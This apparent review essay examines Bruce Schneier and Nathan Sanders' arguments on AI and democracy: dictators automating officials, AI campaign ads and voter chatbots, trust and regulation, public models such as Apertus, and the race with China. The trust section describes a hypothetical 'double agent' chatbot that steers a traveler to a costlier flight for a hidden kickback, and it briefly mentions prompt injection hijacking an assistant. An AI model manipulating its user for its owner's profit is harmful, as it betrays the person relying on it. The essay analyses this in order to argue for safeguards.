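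The total is a poor measure of how much power AI has, since a planned translation tool counts the same as a system that decides where prisoners live. But it does support the book's prediction that officials will adopt AI fastest where the public is watching least.

### Automating a dictatorship

Dictators have more reason than presidents to replace subordinates with AI. In *The AI Autocrat*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, Schneier and the political scientist Seva Gunitsky start from an old problem of authoritarian rule. Dictators need capable generals and officials, but capable people are best placed to overthrow them. Many dictators therefore choose loyal but mediocre people, and the state is run badly as a result.

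Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains how AI might help dictators control their subordinates or do without them. First, it can watch subordinates. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Second, it can replace them. The head of the Russian network RT has said that some of its news anchors don't exist and won't get arrested. Such anchors also won't protest on air, as a Russian television editor did in 2022.

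But engineers have to build and maintain these systems. Schneier and Gunitsky call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose new ones. The ruler can't check their technical work, so they could delay a warning about a coup or decide which threats he sees. Russia already treats its programmers as hard to replace. When many fled in 2022, it gave those who stayed deferments from military service.

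Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, describes another limit, which would remain even if every engineer were loyal. A system for predicting dissent has to set a threshold for suspicion. If the threshold is low, the state punishes innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if it is high, the system misses real opponents.

Gunitsky's argument depends on AI continuing to need human maintainers. He says a prominent researcher told him that these systems would soon run themselves. If that happened, a dictator would no longer have to fear his engineers, but he would depend on AI agents that, according to Schneier, nobody knows how to secure. The Chinese case also shows that ordinary officials can resist. Zero Trust worked well enough to alarm local officials, and the government began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from them.

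### Election disinformation

Schneier's early warnings about AI in elections largely concerned foreign governments. In a 2023 essay in *Fortune*, he wrote that countries such as Russia, China and Iran now had a tool well suited to internet propaganda. The 2024 US election included an AI-generated robocall in President Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in a primary, along with Russian attempts at interference. But according to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council, many of the predicted threats did not appear in large volumes, and AI did not affect the outcomes. Schneier and Sanders accepted this in *The Apocalypse That Wasn't*, their December 2024 review of the evidence.

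In 2026 American campaigns used AI far more openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted $137 million spent through October 11 on 220 ads made at least partly with AI, according to Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that campaigns had spent almost nothing on such ads in the previous cycle, and that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of it. Republican campaigns and their allies made over 80 percent of the ads, often to show opponents beside unpopular Democrats.

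These figures measure spending and don't show that the ads changed anyone's vote, but they fit Schneier's general thesis better than his 2023 warning. The ads cost more than $600,000 each on average, and established participants in American politics paid for them, rather than foreign agents with cheap bots.

Campaigns also use AI for office work. In a September 2026 essay based on new campaign finance disclosures, Schneier and Sanders wrote that AI is fast becoming an essential political tool. The *Washington Post* found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to Slashdot. That is a small share of the candidates on the ballot, but disclosures miss consultants and staff who use their own accounts. In a survey by the consultancy Anchor Change, 87 percent of campaign professionals said they used AI at least several times a week, though those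 who answered may be unusually keen on it. Candidates have a reason to keep their use of AI quiet, since more than 70 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they would think less of a candidate who used AI to help write a speech.

The AI industry's political spending was larger than the total spent on AI-made ads. The Campaign Legal Center, an election-law nonprofit, found that AI developers and a few of their executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Someone who worries mainly about concentrated power would see this spending as a bigger problem than deepfakes.

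### AI that listens to voters

Schneier and Sanders complain that candidates treat AI as another way to broadcast. In *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), they cite Mark Sewards, a British member of Parliament who released an AI avatar of himself, and call the avatar vacuous. They would rather politicians used AI to find out what voters think.

Their best example is Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025 by the engineer Takahiro Anno. He had run for governor of Tokyo the year before with an avatar that answered more than 8,000 questions from voters. The party built a chatbot that interviews people about policy, and connected it to a website where they can read about bills before the legislature. The chatbot asks what they think of a bill and follows up on their answers. Software then combines the interviews into a summary for the party.

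By the time Schneier and Sanders wrote *How Candidates Could Use AI for Good* (2026), voters and the chatbot had exchanged more than 300,000 messages in 16,000 interviews. The average of about 19 messages per interview is much more than a survey form collects. Members of the party, which holds 12 seats in Japan's parliament, have quoted interviews in committee hearings, published a summary of what voters said, and changed their platform in response.

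This is evidence that people will use such a tool and that politicians will act on the results. It doesn't show that the chatbot is why the party won its seats, because voters may have liked the party for other reasons. People who volunteer to talk to a political chatbot are also unlikely to be typical voters, so a party that followed their advice could move away from what other voters want.

The Scottish example is at an earlier stage. CrownShy, a company partly funded by the Scottish government, is building Comhairle, a platform named after the Gaelic word for council. Comhairle is meant to let citizens deliberate together, whereas Team Mirai's chatbot interviews people one at a time. The platform combines AI interviews, software that summarizes different opinions, virtual assemblies and video testimony. Schneier and Sanders describe the design but give no results, so it can't yet support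 their case as Team Mirai does. Both projects are open source, so others can inspect and reuse them.

### Objections to the book

*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* calls *Rewiring Democracy* an important book but criticizes Schneier and Sanders for listing uses of AI "without evaluating how well they actually perform". Each chapter describes a promising use and then warns that the powerful could abuse it, leaving the reader unsure which outcome is more likely. The review also finds the remedies vague and questions what transparency would achieve when, as Schneier and Sanders admit, even the engineers who build AI can't explain its outputs.

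The criticism of the evidence is fair, though Team Mirai now partly answers it. At Data & Society's October 2025 event *A Roadmap for Rewiring Democracy in the Age of AI*, Schneier said that people who see only harm in AI would miss its benefits and be unable to steer it. This is a good reason to experiment, but it doesn't show which experiments work.

If AI helps powerful people shape the law, they can block the remedies that would restrain them. Schneier largely concedes this in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), where he writes that very little will get done "as long as money controls politics". The book's recommendations describe what a healthy democracy would do about AI, but they are less helpful on how to start those reforms in an unhealthy one.

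Other critics worry that AI would weaken voters' control even if everyone meant well. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024) that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions, though they could help people inform themselves and hold leaders to account. One of their reasons is that taking part in democracy has value in itself, which is lost when a machine does it. Schneier and Sanders have suggested that AI might one day act as a citizen's voting proxy. They accept that many people will object, and they call worries about human agency legitimate. Team Mirai's system is less ambitious, since elected people still make the decisions. But its designers choose what the chatbot asks and how the software condenses thousands of answers, and both choices can change what voters appear to want.

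Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that a campaign's chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the candidate doesn't endorse. Schneier and Sanders would hold companies responsible for what their AI says, and they cite a ruling that made Air Canada honor a discount its chatbot had offered. That remedy doesn't work as well in politics, because voters can't sue a candidate for breaking a campaign promise. They can vote against the candidate next time, but only if they know what the promise was, and no journalist or opponent hears every conversation when a chatbot holds thousands of them in private.

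## Trust, regulation and public AI

Schneier expects most people to put their trust every day in machines that work for someone else, as a voter does when relying on a campaign's chatbot. His case for regulation starts from this expectation. In *AI and Trust*, a talk at the Harvard Kennedy School in September 2023, he argued that people will mistake AI for a friend, that the companies behind it will take advantage of the mistake, and that government has to make AI safe to rely on. He gave an extended version at the RSA security conference in April 2025, which adds the problem of integrity.

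### Friends and services

Schneier distinguishes interpersonal trust, which relies on the morals and reputation of people we know, from social trust, which relies on laws and technologies to make strangers and services predictable. A friend or the post office can take a package across town, but only the post office's method can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Schneier admits that social trust works through rules that take little account of circumstances and can build in prejudice.

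People use the word "trust" for both friends and services, so they easily treat a service as a friend. Companies encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier thinks AI will make the mistake much more common, because it talks like a person and because a useful assistant has to know a lot about its user. Nobody mistakes a government office for a person, since it looks bureaucratic, but a chatbot sounds like a person even though a company built and controls it. Schneier regards the friendly manner as a design choice, since the company could make the chatbot sound more like a search engine.

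His main example is a chatbot that recommends an airline because the airline pays the chatbot's maker. Suppose, with invented figures, that one airline charges $300 for a flight and another charges $340 for a similar one but pays the AI company $25 per booking. The chatbot recommends the $340 flight and mentions its slightly better departure time. Everything it says is true, but the traveler pays $40 more so that the AI company can earn $25. A search page would at least let the traveler compare several results, whereas a chatbot may give only one answer and have enough information about the traveler to pick the most persuasive reason for it. Schneier calls such an assistant a double agent, because it appears to work for the user while also working for its owner.

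He based this prediction on the older internet, where Google, Facebook and Amazon already sold placement in their results and feeds. By January 2026, according to an essay listed on Schneier on Security, he and Sanders saw the AI industry copying social media and preparing to sell ads. Labeled ads show that companies have the incentive, but not that any company has secretly changed its chatbot's advice.

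Schneier concludes that government has to supply the trust that the market won't. People board planes and eat in restaurants without checking anything themselves, because the people in charge have to follow safety rules. But in one of his own examples, a company created much of the social trust. He says that taxi driving used to be one of the country's most dangerous jobs, and that Uber changed this by tracking drivers and passengers and having them rate each other. Uber presumably did this because frightened customers are bad for business. The argument for regulation is strongest in cases like the airline kickback, where the company profits from the betrayal and the customer is unlikely to notice.

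### The laws he wants

Across the two versions, Schneier asks for several kinds of law:

- Transparency laws would make companies disclose when they use AI, how they trained it, and what biases it has.
- Safety laws would govern when and how AI and robots may affect the world.
- Limits on double agents would restrict how much an AI may spy on its users and when it may manipulate them.
- Security standards would set a minimum for the computers that run AI and for any AI that deals with the outside world.
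- A fiduciary duty would oblige whoever holds a person's data to act in that person's best interests, as doctors and lawyers must. The 2025 version leaves this out.

A transparency law could make the company disclose the $25 payment, though many people ignore such notices. A fiduciary duty would forbid the company from putting its commission ahead of the traveler's interests, but a court might struggle to decide which flight was really better. Security standards address outside attackers, such as an airline that uses prompt injection to hijack an otherwise trustworthy assistant. The traveler would get the same bad advice and couldn't tell who was responsible.

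Schneier argues that AI regulation should bind companies and the people who run them, because an AI has no agency and some human is always responsible for what it does. He says the European Union got this wrong by trying to "regulate the AIs and not the humans behind them". He first made this criticism when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and repeated it after the Act passed in 2024.

This misdescribes the law. The Act's duties fall on organizations and people, mainly the "providers" who develop AI systems and the "deployers" who use them, and fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A narrower version of his criticism is fairer. The Act assigns many duties according to what a system is for, and its strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, wouldn't normally cover a travel assistant. The assistant's maker would have to let people know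 that they were talking to an AI, but that wouldn't reveal a kickback. The Act also bans some manipulation, but only where significant harm is likely, and $40 is unlikely to count. An older EU consumer rule against undisclosed paid placement in search results is closer to what Schneier wants.

Courts have begun to hold companies responsible without waiting for new laws. An essay on Schneier on Security recounts that in June 2026 a German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it considered an expression of the company's own business. In another essay on the site, Schneier and the political scientist Allison Stanger describe a wrongful-death suit against Character.AI over its chatbot. The company argued that users had a free-speech right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law didn't apply because the company was providing a service. The judge accepted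 neither argument. The case also shows a risk in Schneier's use of the word "service", which is a useful reminder to customers but can also give the company a legal defense. Lawsuits also help only people who know that something went wrong, so they wouldn't help the traveler.

Schneier also wants US states to be free to make their own AI rules. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) opposed a ban like the one Senator Ted Cruz had proposed, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. That December the Trump administration ordered officials to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them.

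Social trust also depends on technology, and Schneier's own contribution here is Solid, a standard for personal data stores. His employer, Inrupt, develops products for it. He describes an "active wallet" that would keep a person's emails, purchases and fitness records in one place and let the owner decide which apps may read or change them. An AI assistant could then use the data on the owner's behalf. This would limit what companies learn about people, but an assistant with permission to read the wallet could still favor an airline that paid to be recommended. Schneier says standards like Solid won't be enough without government.

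### What counts as public AI

Schneier wants regulation to restrain companies, but he also wants some AI that companies don't own. He defines a public model as one "built by the public for the public". Universities, nonprofits or governments would build it, and anyone could run it and build on it. Its makers would answer to the public politically as well as through the market. A corporate model doesn't qualify just because people may use it for free or a government has licensed it. An open model that anyone can examine and modify isn't enough either, because a company may still decide how to train the next version.

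The definition leaves two problems unresolved. A nonprofit can build a model without giving voters any say in it. Schneier also asks for openness, but he wants some public models to learn from private data, such as a medical model trained on everyone's health records, which nobody could publish for others to check.

He and Sanders made the proposal in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they conceded that the US government was no "perfect beacon of transparency" but thought it riskier to leave AI entirely to Silicon Valley. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) added in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy* that Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled about two-thirds of the cloud computing market that AI developers depend on. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier compared a public option to public roads and the postal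 service. The public option would guarantee access and set a standard for private companies without replacing them.

Schneier (2026) made the proposal more specific in *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, an essay with Sanders that urged Canada to spend its $2 billion AI computing program on its own model instead of attracting American companies. OpenAI, which was seeking Canadian government business at the time, had flagged the ChatGPT conversations of the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but had turned down employees who wanted to tell the police. Schneier and Sanders argued that a democracy should decide openly how to handle such cases. One reader asked whether a national chatbot would then have to watch every resident, a problem the essay doesn't solve.

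Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan, policy researchers at the Munk School, warned that Canada cannot achieve full AI sovereignty because the supply chain is global (Lowey, 2026, *Fully sovereign AI is not possible for Canada*). But a public agency can control a model that runs on imported chips, so this is a weaker objection to public AI than it looks. Canada's national strategy followed in June. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Think Twice* criticizes it for concluding that Canadians "need to trust in its promise" if the country is to thrive. By Schneier's reasoning, a government should make AI trustworthy before asking people to trust it.

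### Shares, taxes and nationalization

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a different kind of public ownership, in which the government would take 50 percent of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Voting shares and board seats would let the government block harmful decisions, and a sovereign wealth fund would share the profits with the public. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) accepts both aims but argues that the method would backfire. A government that owned half of these companies would gain whenever their value rose, so it would be tempted to weaken regulation and suppress their competitors.

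Their main evidence is Norway, where they say that the sovereign wealth fund's holdings in oil companies haven't made those companies greener, and that dependence on oil has held back the government's climate policy. But the fund usually owns only a few percent of a company, so its record doesn't show what an owner with half the votes could do. Norway has also charged its offshore oil producers a carbon tax since 1991. The example makes the conflict of interest plausible but doesn't show that it would defeat the plan.

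Supporters of public ownership also appeal to fairness. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan of the Michigan candidate Abdul El-Sayed, points out that public money funded the research behind the internet and that humanity created the data on it. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would repay the public through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centers use. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that in March they had demanded that AI companies bear the costs they cause, including lost jobs. An energy tax is a crude way to do that, because a company would owe less if its model replaced more workers but used less electricity.

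Schneier and Sanders prefer to influence how companies behave through a public option, which would give customers an alternative that private companies have to match. In June they wrote that the idea was not to seize corporate AI. They made an exception in August, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argued that the two companies might never be profitable, since their models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months, and compete with similar models that others give away. They proposed that if investors abandoned the companies, the government should turn their research into national laboratories and their computing into something like a public utility.

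The two essays are compatible, because a government agency with no shareholders has no stock price to protect. But under the August plan, a public laboratory would have to spend far less than its private rivals. Schneier and Sanders note that Congress manages $200 billion a year in research and development. In another essay, listed on Schneier on Security, they say that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were expected to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026 alone. Schneier and Sanders welcome spending less, and would also cut salaries to civil-service levels and let unhappy employees leave. But they also say that much of the companies' value lies in their talented staff, and Meta has reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years. The government could therefore lose the best researchers when it took over the companies.

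On November 25, three weeks after the midterm elections, Schneier and Sanders published a three-point plan for AI regulation, addressed to the Democrats. They wrote in its opening on Schneier on Security that the party had no compelling policy on AI, even though AI was behind much of the economic disruption and political corruption that had brought voters to the polls. The proposal for a public AI alternative, which dates from 2023, was now part of an appeal to one party.

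### Apertus

Switzerland has gone furthest in building the kind of public AI Schneier describes, and he cites the Swiss example in nearly every recent essay on the subject. Apertus is a language model from two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, according to *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*, and 40 percent of the data was not in English.

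The developers published the training data, code and methods along with the model. Heise's *Apertus tested* reports that they applied websites' current rules against automated copying even to pages collected earlier. EPFL's *Apertus* page puts the investment in this and related models at more than 10 million processor hours on a public supercomputer, plus funding from the board that oversees the universities. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the computing would cost about $30 million. That excludes salaries, but it is far less than the billions that leading companies spend.

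The low price comes with a large gap in performance. Schneier estimated in March 2026 that Apertus was a year or two behind the major corporate models, which he considered "more than adequate for the vast majority of applications". In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Ibrahim (2026) reports that an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that uses Apertus, put the gap at about two years at launch and called that enormous in this field. The Swiss AI Initiative describes the model on its *Apertus* website as competitive with top open models of its size. But Ibrahim reports that the original 70-billion-parameter version scored well behind such models in programming, mathematics and reasoning on the team's own benchmarks.

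Apertus also has a mixed record in use. Developers had downloaded it more than four million times by September 2026, though its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments and a hundred or so adapted versions. The canton of Ticino decided to use it to translate administrative documents, a task that suits it because it is strong in Swiss languages and can handle sensitive files. The Zurich agency Liip tested it for answering citizens' questions but hasn't used it for clients. Version 1.5, released in July, gave better answers, but they still too often included claims that its sources didn't support. It also performs worse than other open models as an agent.

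*Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), replies that comparing Apertus with ChatGPT misses the point, because Apertus is a research project that trains specialists and provides a base on which others can build. This is a good defense of the Swiss spending, but it helps Schneier less, because he wants public models to put competitive pressure on companies. He and Sanders call Apertus only "suggestive" of such pressure, and they name no company that has changed its behavior because of it.

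Part of the gap comes from a principle that makes Apertus attractive, which is that its developers refuse data that companies use. They also already take up a large share of Switzerland's public computing. Openness alone doesn't explain the gap, since Schneier and Sanders say Chinese and open-source models are only a few months behind the leaders. Many developers of such models release the finished model but not the training data. A government could adapt one cheaply, but it would have no say over how the original was made. Public models can already do useful work in narrow areas, but Apertus gives little reason to expect one that rivals the best commercial agents.

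Apertus also meets Schneier's political test only in part. Anyone can inspect it, and Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) describes a September 2026 agreement under which volunteers who use the privacy company Proton's assistant will supply feedback to improve Apertus. But inspecting a model or sending comments gives people much less power than voting on how it should behave.

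### The government as owner

A government that runs AI could use it against its own citizens. Readers of Schneier's blog raised this objection to nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic, several of them with the current US administration in mind. *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (Parker and Potts, 2026) cites an OECD survey of 33 countries in which 41 percent of people did not trust their government to use AI transparently.

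A dispute that Schneier has written about gives critics of public AI an argument. In late February 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic as a supplier because the company would not let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Schneier and Sanders responded in an essay on Schneier on Security that the public shouldn't count on either side and should renovate its democratic institutions instead. That is a sensible long-term aim, but if the government had owned Anthropic, there would have been no outside company to refuse the Pentagon.

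The danger depends on the form public AI takes. The Swiss developers can't easily use Apertus to spy on people who download it and run it on their own computers, and anyone who dislikes it can choose another model. A federal agency that ran the country's most popular chatbots would hold millions of private conversations. This objection is much weaker against Schneier's original proposal, in which a public model competes with private ones, than against the nationalization plan. Nationalization would need strong legal protections before the government took over, and a sudden market collapse would be a bad time to write them.

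### The race with China

Opponents of regulation often say it would let China win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety rules in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Mark Zuckerberg warned in 2026 that delaying American models "even by a month" could add significant risk, according to Pixel Envy's *The U.S. Anti-China Tech Protectionism Racket From a Middle Power*. Both men have money at stake, though they could still be right.

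Schneier answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2019 *Foreign Policy* essay with the Harvard computer scientist James Waldo. The worry then was that China's unrestrained surveillance would give it more data and therefore better AI. Schneier and Waldo replied that this argument suited people who wanted to justify surveillance, and that it rested on a misunderstanding of how AI and AI research work. Their reply supports privacy laws but doesn't cover safety tests or security standards, which could slow a company down even if it had all the data it wanted.

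Others have filled in some of the missing argument. China regulates AI too, and Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described Beijing as leading the way with rules for algorithms and chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear which side they would help. That argument covers rules about long-term dangers such as hostile superintelligence, but not most of the laws Schneier wants. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further, arguing that removing safeguards makes a country less secure.

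Some of Schneier's proposals would slow American companies more than others. Requiring an AI assistant to disclose payments from airlines wouldn't delay a new model, and a public model would add to a country's AI research. Mandatory security testing before release might take weeks. If Chinese developers are only a few months behind, as Schneier and Sanders say, those weeks would use up a noticeable part of the American lead, and supporters of testing have to argue that the added security is worth the delay.
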